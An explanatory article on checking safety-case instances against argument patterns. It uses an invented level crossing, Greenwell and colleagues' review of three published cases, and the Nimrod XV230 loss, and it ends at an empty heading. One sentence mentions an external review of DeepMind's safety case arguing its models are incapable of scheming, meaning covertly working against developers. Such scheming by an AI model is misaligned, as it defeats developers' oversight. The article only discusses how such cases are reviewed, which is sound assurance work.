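# Checking that a safety case follows its argument pattern correctly and omits no evidence

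## Safety cases, argument patterns and the ways an instance can fail

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Regulators and standards call for one in nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, railway signalling, military aviation and some medical devices. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" when the argument may be about a property other than safety, such as security. Arguments for similar systems resemble one another, so engineers often start a new case from an argument pattern, a reusable outline with blanks to fill in. Filling in the blanks for a particular system produces an instance of the pattern. An instance can appear to follow its pattern and still fail to show that the system is safe, often because it lacks a claim or an item of evidence needed to support the conclusion.

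Safety case practice goes back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, though its conceptual basis dates from the 1990s, according to Habli and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Cases*. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, links the change in thinking to a run of serious accidents, including the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. The industries concerned already had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes, and compliance with such codes had been the norm in Europe. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes how responsibility then moved back to developers and operators, who had to construct and present their own well-reasoned argument.

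The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, usually with several teams contributing, and other people decide whether to accept it. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists certification bodies, auditors and regulators as assessors. Customers who will operate the system and members of the public it may affect also have a stake. The case should inform decisions throughout the system's life, from accepting the basic concept to retiring the equipment. Early on, it may contain claims with no evidence yet. SCSC calls these aspirational claims and asks for critical review so that they do not become self-fulfilling.

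### Drawing the argument

A safety case can run to many documents. For electronic railway signalling, the European standard EN 50129 prescribes six parts, one of which, the technical safety report, has six sections. Finding the argument across these documents is hard, and reviewers complain of having to do "industrial archaeology". Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s so that authors could show the argument as a diagram.

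In this invented example, a road crosses a railway on the level, and the crossing's control system has three functions that affect safety. Train detection senses an approaching train and starts the closing sequence. Road warning flashes the lights and lowers the barriers. Obstacle detection checks for a vehicle left between the barriers and, if it finds one, raises a barrier to let the vehicle out.

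SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols an author would use to argue that this system is safe:

- A goal is a rectangle containing one claim, such as "The crossing control system is safe".
- A strategy is a parallelogram describing how a claim breaks down into subclaims, for instance "Argument over each safety-related function".
- A solution is a circle that refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
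- A context element supplies information needed to interpret a claim or strategy. Here it would hold the list of the three functions.
- An assumption, an oval marked "A", is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, such as "No train on this line exceeds 120 km/h". A similar oval marked "J" holds a justification, the author's reason for a choice.
- A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not carried the argument further at that point.

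Two kinds of arrow join the symbols. One attaches context, assumptions and justifications, and the other shows support. Only goals, strategies and solutions may support a goal, and only goals may support a strategy. No goal may support itself, even through a long chain, and a program can check all of these rules.

An author who draws two goals beneath a third is asserting that the lower two, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. The strategy only describes that step. SCSC advises that a reader should be able to delete every strategy from the diagram without changing the logic. It also states that GSN only documents an asserted argument and does not establish that the argument is true.

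### What a pattern adds

Engineers were reusing safety arguments long before anyone wrote argument patterns, mostly by copying and pasting text from the last project. Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, proposed writing down the reusable parts explicitly. A year later, they warned that when engineers copy an argument, the new system's context may differ from the old one's, and that nobody can trace where a faulty argument has spread. *Safety Case Patterns*, also by Kelly and McDermid, borrows its remedy, the design pattern, from software engineers, who had taken the idea from the architect Christopher Alexander.

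Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis contains a collection of such patterns. *Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA report (Denney and Pai, 2015), lists them, including arguments from fault trees, arguments over hazards and the functional decomposition used below. GSN users agreed a first community standard in 2011, and its third version appeared in 2021. SCSC keeps a public catalogue of 24 published patterns and states the intent of each.

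A pattern uses the ordinary GSN symbols and a few more:

- Parameters stand in curly brackets, as in "{System X} is safe". A small triangle under an element shows that someone still has to replace the parameter with something concrete.
- A solid ball on an arrow means multiplicity: the author repeats whatever lies below it, once per function or once per hazard. A label such as *n* gives the number.
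- A hollow ball means that the part below is optional.
- A solid diamond means a choice among alternatives, with a label such as "1 of 3".

A checker uses these symbols to determine what an instance may look like, so small differences in reading them matter. SCSC requires at least one copy for a ball without a label. Denney and Pai, who worked from the 2011 edition, read the ball as zero or more. On their reading, an argument "over all hazards" that discusses no hazards could still match its pattern. SCSC also requires authors to fill in or remove every pattern symbol before they deliver the finished argument, unless they supply a separate table of data that fills the blanks completely.

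A pattern should include both a diagram and written notes on the pattern's intent, the circumstances in which it applies, the work that remains after someone has used it, and its known pitfalls. Kelly and McDermid considered it more important, for safety, to record where a pattern should *not* be used than where it should.

Their one fully documented example, a pattern for the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), shows why. The pattern sorts hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible, and gives each class its own line of argument. According to the notes, the three definitions must together cover every level of risk. Suppose a company defines "negligible" as less than one death in a million years and "tolerable" as between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. A hazard that falls between the two classes gets no goal, but nothing in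 the finished diagram looks wrong.

### The crossing, function by function

Kelly and McDermid used a functional decomposition argument to introduce the pattern symbols. Its elements are:

- the top goal, "{System X} is Safe";
- a strategy, "Argument by claiming safety of all safety-related functions implemented by system";
- a context element holding the list of those functions, with *n* as their number;
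- a goal "{Function Y} is safe", repeated *n* times;
- either a goal that "interactions between system functions are non-hazardous" or a goal that all system functions are independent, with no interactions.

Kelly and McDermid suggest taking the list of functions from a functional hazard analysis, a study of what harm could follow if each function failed or misbehaved.

For the crossing, *n* is 3, and the author writes one safety goal each for train detection, road warning and obstacle detection. The author cannot claim that the three are independent, because train detection exists partly to start the road warning, and so has to argue that their interactions are harmless. A program that compared the instance with the pattern would also have accepted the independence goal, since the pattern allows either.

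Three functions give three pairs to consider. (In general *n* functions give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a system with ten functions has 45.) Each pair at the crossing could hide a hazard that no test of a single function would reveal:

- **Train detection and road warning.** Train detection gives 25 seconds' notice, exactly as specified. The barriers may take up to 30 seconds to come down, also as specified. The train can arrive first.
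- **Road warning and obstacle detection.** A car is stuck between the barriers, so obstacle detection raises one to free it. Raising the barrier is the right response for that car, but it also lets the next car in ahead of the train.
- **Train detection and obstacle detection.** Both run on one processor. While it analyses a camera image it can miss the signal that announces a second train.

Checking each pair of functions is only a minimum, because the interaction goal, as worded, covers every interaction, including any that arises only when all three functions are active together.

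### Three faulty instances

In one version of the argument, the context element lists three functions, but the author has written goals only for train detection and road warning, leaving out obstacle detection. Even excellent evidence for those two goals doesn't show that obstacle detection works. A program can easily catch this fault by counting three functions in the list but only two branches in the diagram.

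The same omission is much harder to see if it happens earlier. Suppose the engineers did their hazard analysis before anyone added obstacle detection to the design, and never repeated it. The list now has two functions, *n* is 2, there are two function goals, and the interaction argument covers the one remaining pair, so everything matches. Only somebody who knows the crossing, or who compares the list with the current design, will notice the omission. SCSC similarly says of review in general that noticing when an argument has left something out takes extensive domain knowledge.

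**A missing interaction claim.** In another version, all three function goals are present and well supported, but the author makes no claim about interactions. All three goals could be true and the crossing could still kill someone in any of the ways just described. Taxonomies of faulty safety arguments call this omission of key evidence, where an otherwise complete argument lacks something its validity depends on.

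The basic rules of GSN do not catch the fault, because they allow a goal to rest on three others. A comparison with Kelly and McDermid's pattern does catch it, since their pattern requires one of the two interaction goals. But this works only with the right pattern. SCSC illustrates "divide and conquer" reasoning with a small diagram in which the safety of a system rests on the safety of sub-systems A, B and C, with no claim about how they interact. The diagram is only meant to show how to split a goal. If a company adopted it as a pattern, instances that conformed exactly would all lack a claim about interactions.

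**A test plan in place of a test result.** The remaining version has every goal the pattern calls for and a solution at the end of every branch. The solution under "Obstacle detection is safe" is "Obstacle Detection Test Plan, issue 2". A plan only describes intended tests, which may not have been run yet or which the detector may have failed.

A structural check would not detect this problem. Under the rules, a solution should be a noun phrase that refers to an item of evidence, and a document's title is a noun phrase. SCSC recommends placing a goal directly above each solution to state exactly what that item shows, which would expose the problem. For the plan, an honest author could write only "Tests for obstacle detection have been specified", which is much weaker than the claim above it.

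Replacing the plan with a test report would help but might not be enough. The report could be about an earlier version of the software, which SCSC gives as an example of a subtle relevance problem. It could also cover only lorries in daylight, even though the claim covers any vehicle at any hour.

### Four questions to ask of an instance

These faults call for different checks, and it helps to keep the checks apart:

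1. **Does the pattern apply here?** The system and its setting have to be of the kind for which the reasoning in the pattern works.
2. **Does the instance conform structurally?** Its elements, links and numbers of branches must all be ones that the pattern allows.
3. **Is each step valid?** If all the subclaims are true, they must establish the claim above them.
4. **Is the evidence sufficient?** Each item must be strong enough and relevant enough to justify accepting the claim to which the author has attached it.

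Reviewers can easily skip the question of whether the pattern applies, because someone has already chosen it before they see the instance. Functional decomposition suits a system whose hazards come from what its functions do. The crossing has other hazards. Even when all three functions work properly and do not interfere with one another, a technician can get an electric shock from the control cabinet, and a cyclist can catch a wheel in the groove beside the rail. If the top goal concerns the whole crossing and not just its control functions, this pattern on its own is the wrong one. Kelly and McDermid printed the diagram only to illustrate the symbols, so they left out the usual notes, and anyone who takes the pattern from it has to work out its limits themselves.

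Computers are best at checking structural conformance, but it is easy to read too much into a pass. A structural check compares shapes, arrows and counts. It does not examine the design of the crossing, so it cannot detect that the list of functions is out of date. It also cannot distinguish a plan from a result without further information about what each document is. Denney and Pai, who built a tool that fills in patterns automatically from a formal definition, divide the work between the tool and engineers. Automation gives assurance that an instance is well formed and meets its specification. Engineers can then spend their time choosing suitable patterns, looking for fallacies and gaps in the abstract argument, and deciding what evidence the claims require.

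Conformance is still useful. If someone has shown that a pattern's reasoning holds however an author fills in the blanks, then every conforming instance inherits that valid reasoning, and a reviewer need not recheck it everywhere the pattern is used. Instances also inherit the pattern's faults, as in the sub-system sketch. Conformance doesn't establish whether the pattern suits the system or whether the documents cited as evidence support the claims, so both still need checking for each new instance.

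An argument that fails a structural check is not necessarily a bad one either. An author who noticed the shock hazard might add a goal about electrical safety beside the function goals. The pattern has no place for that goal, so the instance would no longer conform, but the added goal would improve the argument.

The review procedure in the SCSC standard follows a similar order. Reviewers first check that they understand the argument, then that it is well formed, and then that the author has explained it fully enough to judge. They then criticise the reasoning and audit the evidence, which includes opening the cited documents to see that they exist and support the claims. If an argument fails one stage, there may be little point in continuing. The well-formedness check is looser than a check for conformance to a pattern because it applies the general rules of GSN, so the crossing argument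 would pass it even without its interaction claim.

SCSC uses the logician's definitions, in which an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The test plan does not make the argument invalid, because the reasoning from the three function goals and the interaction goal is unaffected, but one premise has no support. SCSC describes an argument in that state as valid but unsupported, and the case as a whole as not yet sound.

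Few real safety arguments are valid in this strict sense from top to bottom. SCSC describes them as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain, and warns reviewers not to pursue a deductive argument that nobody could write. That warning is in some tension with the strict definition. One way to ease the tension is to apply the strict definition only between claims, where a reviewer can look for any way in which the subclaims could all be true and the upper claim false. Evidence cannot make the lowest claims certain. A thousand successful tests of the obstacle detector don't guarantee that the next one will succeed, so the reviewer has to judge how much support is enough for the risk involved.

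An invalid step shows that the safety case fails to establish its conclusion, not that the system is unsafe. The crossing whose argument lacks an interaction claim may still be safe. The engineers may have examined all three pairs and fixed the barrier timing without writing any of it down. Correcting the case might take an afternoon of paperwork or a redesign of the barriers, and nobody can tell which without examining the interactions.

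## Three published safety cases reviewed for faulty reasoning

The faults in the crossing argument also occur in safety cases for real systems. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, reviewed three published cases and counted 45 pieces of faulty reasoning. Five omitted key evidence. Two more made no claim about interactions, like the crossing argument that covered only the individual functions.

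Greenwell and two co-authors worked at the University of Virginia, and the fourth author, Michael Holloway, worked at NASA. They presented the study at a system safety conference in Albuquerque in the summer of 2006. Their interest came from analysing several failed systems, including a warning system for low-flying aircraft whose failure contributed to a major airline accident. The safety arguments for such systems sometimes rested on incomplete or faulty reasoning, and the group suspected that the problem was widespread.

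### How the review worked

The group searched for publicly available safety arguments and found eight, from fields including commuter rail, car engineering and nuclear engineering. They picked three that were organised clearly enough for non-experts to follow.

One of the three safety cases concerned a plan by Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, to halve the minimum vertical distance between aircraft at cruising heights from 2,000 feet to 1,000. Before the change, Emma Kelly reported for FlightGlobal that it would create six new flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Eurocontrol listed failing to finish the safety case in time as one of three major risks to the programme. According to a working paper published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the case was meant to prove that reduced separation met the criteria in Eurocontrol's own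 safety policy for it.

Another came from Nagra, the Swiss cooperative that plans the disposal of radioactive waste. Nagra argued that a clay formation in northern Switzerland, the Opalinus Clay, is stable enough for a repository to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. The third, a preliminary study for Eurocontrol, examined how one might argue that all of its member states' airspace is safe under a single air traffic organisation.

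Two of the authors, identified only as reviewer A and reviewer B, read all three cases independently. Both knew the basics of fallacies from philosophy, and they took their descriptions of each fallacy from a textbook by T. Edward Damer. When a piece of reasoning looked faulty, the reviewer highlighted it and explained the problem in a short note. Afterwards they pooled their notes and agreed which comments described real fallacies. They judged the form of each argument and took no position on whether the airspace or the repository was safe.

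| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of prose | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Greenwell and colleagues published the totals but not the overlap between the two reviewers' findings. The sum of the reviewers' counts includes each shared finding twice, so subtracting the total from that sum gives the overlap. For reduced separation, the overlap is 15 + 18 − 29 = 4.

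The whole-airspace diagrams had seven fallacies a page, the reduced separation diagrams about three, and the Opalinus Clay argument one in eleven pages. Both reviewers found the Opalinus Clay argument the most compelling, and it was the only one they read in prose. This is weak evidence against diagrams, because a diagram exposes each reasoning step, which may make bad steps easier to spot, and because the whole-airspace diagrams were an early sketch.

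### Training that someone has specified

One branch of the reduced separation argument concerns the training flight crews needed for the new rules. Its claim is that there is "sufficient direct evidence of [flight crew] training design validity", or roughly, good evidence that the training as designed is the right training. Three of its four premises are that various aspects of the training programme have been specified, and only the other one bears on whether the design is valid.

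A training programme can be specified in detail and still teach crews the wrong thing. The fault is similar to the one in the crossing's test plan, and a structural check would miss it too, because all four statements in the branch are properly connected to the claim. Three of them are irrelevant, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the remaining one is enough to support the claim.

Damer calls this "using the wrong reasons", and it accounts for 16 of the 29 findings in the reduced separation case. Fifteen of the 16 were the same inference, which Eurocontrol used repeatedly. In effect, the inference was a faulty informal pattern, and each reuse copied the fault. Counting that inference once would cut the total from 29 to 15.

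### Caution without evidence

Nagra wrote that it had treated uncertainties in its risk assessment with "a pessimistic or conservative approach". In engineering, a conservative assumption errs towards making the outcome look worse than it will be. The argument relies heavily on this claim because it covers the next ten million years, and nobody can wait to compare the calculations with events. The reviewers found no evidence for the claim. To support it, Nagra would have had to identify the uncertain quantities and show that the values it chose for them err on the pessimistic side.

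The reviewers also questioned how Nagra had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse. A panel of experts chose them, and Nagra described the process but not the scenarios the panel had rejected. A critic could always argue that one of the rejected scenarios was the important one. Greenwell and colleagues recommended naming some of them and giving the panel's reasons for rejecting them. Readers can easily overlook this kind of omission, because everything in the document may be correct and the missing material concerns possibilities that its authors decided not to pursue.

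Greenwell and colleagues also criticized an assumption Nagra made when considering whether future people might dig into the repository, which was that those people would have present-day technology or moderate developments of it. An unforeseen invention could make the analysis worthless, though they conceded that it is hard to imagine how anyone could avoid the assumption.

### Safe regions and an unsafe airspace

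The whole-airspace study contained two alternative arguments for the same top claim, that "the airspace is safe". One was based on the safety of each area and the other on the rules for the airspace as a whole. Neither covered what happens between areas, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

A claim about the whole airspace can be false even if every regional claim is true. For example, a controller in one region might clear an aircraft to cross the boundary at 35,000 feet when no other traffic in that region is near it. In the neighbouring region, another aircraft is approaching the same point at the same height, properly separated from everything its own controller is handling. Both controllers have kept their region's rules, but the two aircraft can still meet at the boundary if the handover message comes late.

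Both reviewers flagged this as fallacious composition, the mistake of inferring that a whole has some property because each of its parts does. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) write the missing premise, that the parts do not interact, in logical notation. Adding that premise wouldn't work for airspace, because aircraft cross between regions all day. Eurocontrol would have needed to argue that the interactions are harmless, which is the other option in the functional decomposition pattern.

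### How far the reviewers agreed

Both reviewers found only 8 of the 45 agreed fallacies. Reviewer A found 27 and reviewer B found 26, so either working alone would have missed about two in five.

The reviewers did worst on omissions of key evidence. Reviewer A found four of the five, two in the Opalinus Clay argument and two in the whole-airspace study, and Reviewer B found only the fifth, in the reduced separation case. Both found the two cases of fallacious composition, which are also omissions in the ordinary sense. These may be easier to spot because they follow a recognisable pattern, a list of parts followed by a conclusion about the whole, which prompts the reader to ask how the parts interact. The lack of evidence for Nagra's conservatism has no such pattern. With only seven findings, this explanation is only a guess.

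Some of the disagreement arose because reviewer A flagged the repeated inference in the reduced separation case a few times and then chose to ignore it, whereas reviewer B flagged it every time. But counting that inference as a single finding makes the agreement look worse, since it would then be the only one of 15 distinct findings that the reviewers shared. Each reviewer also identified two instances of ambiguous or misleading language in that case, but they had none in common. Reviewer A had more background in logic and found a wider variety of fallacies.

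The overlap between the reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both missed. In the whole-airspace study, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies, or 40%. If B found about 40% of all the fallacies, B's total of 8 implies that there were about 20, six more than the agreed list contains. This assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to find and that neither reviewer was better at spotting particular kinds. Both assumptions look doubtful here, since A found all four red herrings (irrelevant material that distracts from the point) and B found none.

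Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, cautions against expecting reviewers to agree perfectly, because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies. That could explain why two people give the same fault different names, but not why reviewer B found nothing in the Opalinus Clay case.

Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more fallacies, not to measure consistency. Having both reviewers read everything suits that aim but doubles the labour. An outside team divided the work instead when it reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its AI models are incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how two team members each took a separate branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. This way, the same number of people can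 review more of the argument, but the second reader starts from the first reader's notes and may find it harder to notice an omission that the first reader missed. It also produces no independent counts to compare.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) includes an analysis of agreement among reviewers who scored doubts that an AI model had written about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The reviewers gave each component of a doubt 0 points if it was absent, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific. This fixed scale makes scores easy to compare, but judging doubts that are already written is a different task from noticing an omission.

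### Sorting the fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues started from five existing catalogues of fallacies with 339 entries between them, many of which overlapped. They removed emotional appeals and deliberate deception on the assumption that safety arguments contain neither. They also removed errors of formal deduction, since a machine could check a purely deductive argument, and most errors about cause and effect, since safety arguments rarely try to establish causes. Two of the authors then went through the rest individually and discarded those unlikely to appear in a safety argument. After merging near-duplicates, they had 104 entries across the five catalogues, which they consolidated into 33 fallacies.

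During this process, Greenwell and colleagues dropped two kinds of fallacy that the reviewers had found, which together made up 7 of the 45 findings. One was "drawing the wrong conclusion". The other was "hasty inductive generalisation", which means offering too little evidence for a claim. They dropped it because its definition was broad enough to include most of the other fallacies.

A 2005 technical report by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, an earlier version of the work, applied a taxonomy to the same three safety cases. According to Yuan and colleagues, the report sorted fallacies as Damer does, by whether the premises are irrelevant, unacceptable or insufficient. Readers using Damer's scheme have to know what is wrong with an argument before they can look up the fallacy. The scheme also put fallacious composition among the unacceptable inferences, even though an author can often repair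 it by supplying more evidence. For the 2006 version, the group sorted fallacies by the type of argument in which they tend to appear, so a reviewer who sees statistics, for example, can go straight to the mathematical fallacies.

| Group | Number of fallacies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The author reuses the claim as a premise, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true |
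| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material draws attention away from a weakly supported claim |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The author cites an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison as evidence |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The author makes a mistake in probability or statistics |
| Unsupported assertions | 3 | The author states a claim without evidence |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The author shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds generally |
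| Omission of key evidence | 5 | An otherwise complete argument lacks evidence necessary to establish its validity |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Misleading language leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion |

Omission of key evidence is both a group and an entry in that group, because it has so many special forms. Greenwell and colleagues define four, and the level crossing can illustrate them:

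- Fallacious composition infers a property of the system from its components without considering interactions that might violate it. The crossing argument with three function goals and no interaction claim is an example.
- Fallacious division goes the other way, from the whole to the parts. The crossing has had no accidents in ten years, so the obstacle detector must work. (Perhaps no car has ever stopped between the barriers.)
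- An author ignores available counter-evidence by making a claim without addressing evidence that refutes it. The maintenance log might record a night when the barriers stayed up.
- Oversimplification means relying on a model of the system without showing that the model matches the system. A simulation might show the barriers closing in time, but with train speeds that nobody has compared with the real line.

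An omission can also resemble legitimate reasoning. Arguing from ignorance, a type of unsupported assertion, means claiming that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. "No further hazards are known" is a fallacy if nobody has looked for them, but a reasonable argument if people have searched thoroughly. The two arguments may use the same words in the diagram and differ only in whether the author cites the search. Reviewer A reported this fallacy once in the Opalinus Clay argument, but the two reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound.

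Greenwell and colleagues advise, in a single sentence, that if an argument follows an accepted pattern of reasoning, the reviewer should verify that the author has instantiated the pattern properly and has not omitted evidence. Their paper gives no procedure for either check. They also hoped that knowledge of common fallacies would lead to more robust patterns.

Software could do some of this work, as a later case about satellite software shows, but probably not the hardest part. Other researchers had cited the 2006 study as evidence that logical fallacies are common and that formal logic would help catch them. Graydon sorted the 45 findings into seven kinds and pointed out that none is strictly a formal fallacy, which a machine can detect from an argument's form alone. A theorem prover alone cannot determine how two real components might interact or which evidence matters most to a particular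 claim.

### A procedure for reviewers

Reviewers A and B had a textbook's list of fallacies but no set order of steps to follow. A year after their study, Tim Kelly published a staged review procedure, which SCSC has since adopted in its standard with small changes. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) still used Kelly's procedure as its reference point when describing how people review assurance cases.

The first stage, understanding the argument, is easy with a GSN diagram, though it is worth checking that each strategy describes an approach and doesn't contain a claim. When the argument is hard to find in a prose document, the reviewer may spend so long looking for it that the comments end up being about presentation.

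The next step is to look for faults in the structure: circular arguments, unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role, and fragments unconnected to the rest. If somebody had drawn the Opalinus Clay argument in GSN, the claim of conservatism might have failed this check as an unsupported goal. The reviewer then considers whether the author has explained enough to judge the reasoning. A reviewer of the flight-crew branch could refuse to continue until Eurocontrol had stated what makes a training design "valid".

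Only after this does the reviewer criticise the argument itself, considering six attributes:

- **Coverage:** whether the support extends to the whole conclusion. Evidence about some hazards does not cover a claim about all of them.
- **Dependency:** whether apparently separate items of evidence are truly independent. Two analyses may both start from the same flawed model.
- **Definition:** whether the claim is too narrow or too loose to be useful. SCSC's example is a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".
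- **Directness:** whether the evidence is about the product or only about the process that produced it.
- **Relevance:** whether the evidence bears on the claim at all, which is where three of the four training premises fail.
- **Robustness:** how much could change before the conclusion failed. A system that meets its target by a wide margin usually inspires more confidence than one that just meets it.

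SCSC advises reviewers to name the particular weakness, because an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

When auditing the evidence, the reviewer also judges how far to trust each document, based on who produced and checked it and how many mistakes the reviewer finds.

The hardest task is looking for facts that the author left out. Kelly distinguishes two ways such a fact can damage an argument. A rebuttal directly contradicts a claim, as when the author writes that a certain failure has never occurred and the reviewer finds an incident report describing it. An undercutting fact leaves the premises true, but the conclusion no longer follows from them. For example, if a car is travelling at 80 mph, we can conclude that the driver is breaking the speed limit, unless the car is on a private road. The handover problem undercuts the whole-airspace argument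 in the same way, because every region can be safe without the airspace being safe.

Review usually happens just before approval. SCSC recommends starting earlier, because a bad strategy is easier to replace before anyone has collected evidence for it. If the approving authority will not comment on a draft, people inside the company can take its role and consider what they would find unconvincing.

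### How much the study can show

Greenwell and colleagues reviewed only three safety cases and chose them for readability, not at random, so nobody can calculate from them how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. The paper doesn't give the number of reasoning steps examined, so there is no error rate even for these three. The agreed totals also depend on the judgement of two people who both co-wrote the study, and no one outside it checked whether their findings were right.

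Both Eurocontrol documents were preliminary, and the authors acknowledged that the documents might not reflect final engineering standards. This is a serious qualification for the whole-airspace study, which was exploring whether such an argument was possible. It matters less for reduced separation, which European controllers had been using since January 2002. In both cases the reviewers read only the GSN diagrams, so the surrounding text may have supplied some of what they found missing.

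The reviewers were not experts in air traffic or geology, which probably affected what they could find. They could see that a claim had no support, but they were poorly placed to notice that a hazard was missing. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies aviation accidents, had drawn on his knowledge of how aircraft avoid collisions to criticise the same reduced separation case in 2003. Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and an instruction that resolves one conflict can create another with a third aircraft. In a follow-up note, *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, Ladkin objected that Eurocontrol had too little data to demonstrate its target for collision risk statistically, and that the case contained no other argument that accounted for such conflicts.

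Eurocontrol's managers met Ladkin in Brussels and told him he had misunderstood their argument, but he maintained that the case was flawed. Greenwell and colleagues do not describe the one omission that reviewer B found in the diagrams, so it is unclear whether the omission was related to Ladkin's objection. But a reader who did not know about the collision-avoidance equipment would have had little reason to look for an argument about it.

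Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether their taxonomy helps. Students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set of safety arguments, and the researchers would compare the scores of people with and without the taxonomy. No results appear to have been published. Graydon surveyed the evidence nine years later, and the only data he cited on whether human reviewers miss fallacies was the comparison between reviewers A and B. Yuan and colleagues suggested running their detection software on the same safety cases to see whether it would find the same faults, but had not done so when they published.

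There was even less evidence about patterns. Graydon knew of no data showing that authors routinely omit claims when they fill in a pattern, or that a simple manual review would miss the omissions. He proposed an experiment in which some volunteers would fill in patterns by hand and review the results, others would use a tool that checks the entries, and researchers would compare the number of defects.

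## The Nimrod XV230 safety case and its unresolved hazards

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet about a year earlier. The safety case listed the fire hazard behind the accident, but nobody had assessed it properly.

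In December 2007 the government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation law, to examine how this happened. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, went before Parliament on 28 October 2009. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the loss.

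### How the fire started

A military Board of Inquiry investigated for seven months. It had photographs and recovered recording equipment but not the wreckage, most of which had disappeared from the crash site. Haddon-Cave built on the Board's findings. He had no doubt that the heat came from a duct that carried air at about 400 degrees through a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. The fuel most probably came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. It left the aircraft through a blow-off valve just ahead of the bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again. The next most likely source was a leak from a fuel coupling inside the bay.

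If the overflow explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The danger came from the combination of features that manufacturers added at different times: the original duct in about 1969, an extension to feed an extra air-conditioning pack in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. This was a hazardous interaction, like the one between the crossing's barriers and its obstacle detector.

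### Four years of work and a sign-off

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. By then, the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years, and work on its case had started in 2001. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that looked after the fleet, carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

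When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" (not fully dealt with) and 30% "Unclassified" (not assigned a level of risk). For many of these hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Some were both open and unclassified, including H73, a fire started by the hot duct.

The customer did not learn this at the handover meetings in 2004. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team and QinetiQ could still have found out by reading the reports, but the project team did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen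 and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found the basis for these ratings inadequate and unrealistic. The rupture of the hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 had also been a recent warning.

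He traced much of the carelessness to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for three decades. But the fleet had already lost at least three aircraft, one of them after a fire that could not be put out.

### An argument over hazards

The regulations required a safety case that identified, assessed and mitigated potentially catastrophic hazards. The natural argument has a top claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe, a strategy of addressing every identified hazard, and, for each hazard, a subclaim that it is under control. The evidence is in the hazard log, the project's running record of hazards and what people have done about them.

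Kelly's 1998 collection includes patterns for arguing over hazards, but neither Haddon-Cave's summary nor his speech connects the Nimrod case with a named pattern. The case seems simply to have followed the familiar form. It can therefore be compared only with that general form, not with an official template.

Kelly described a weakness of that argument structure in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, more than a year before the review appeared. An author can draw one goal, "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", and support it with one solution that refers to the hazard log. The diagram looks the same whether every hazard in the log is closed or 40% of them are open. For each open hazard, the log lacks the finished assessment it should contain.

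### Applying the four questions

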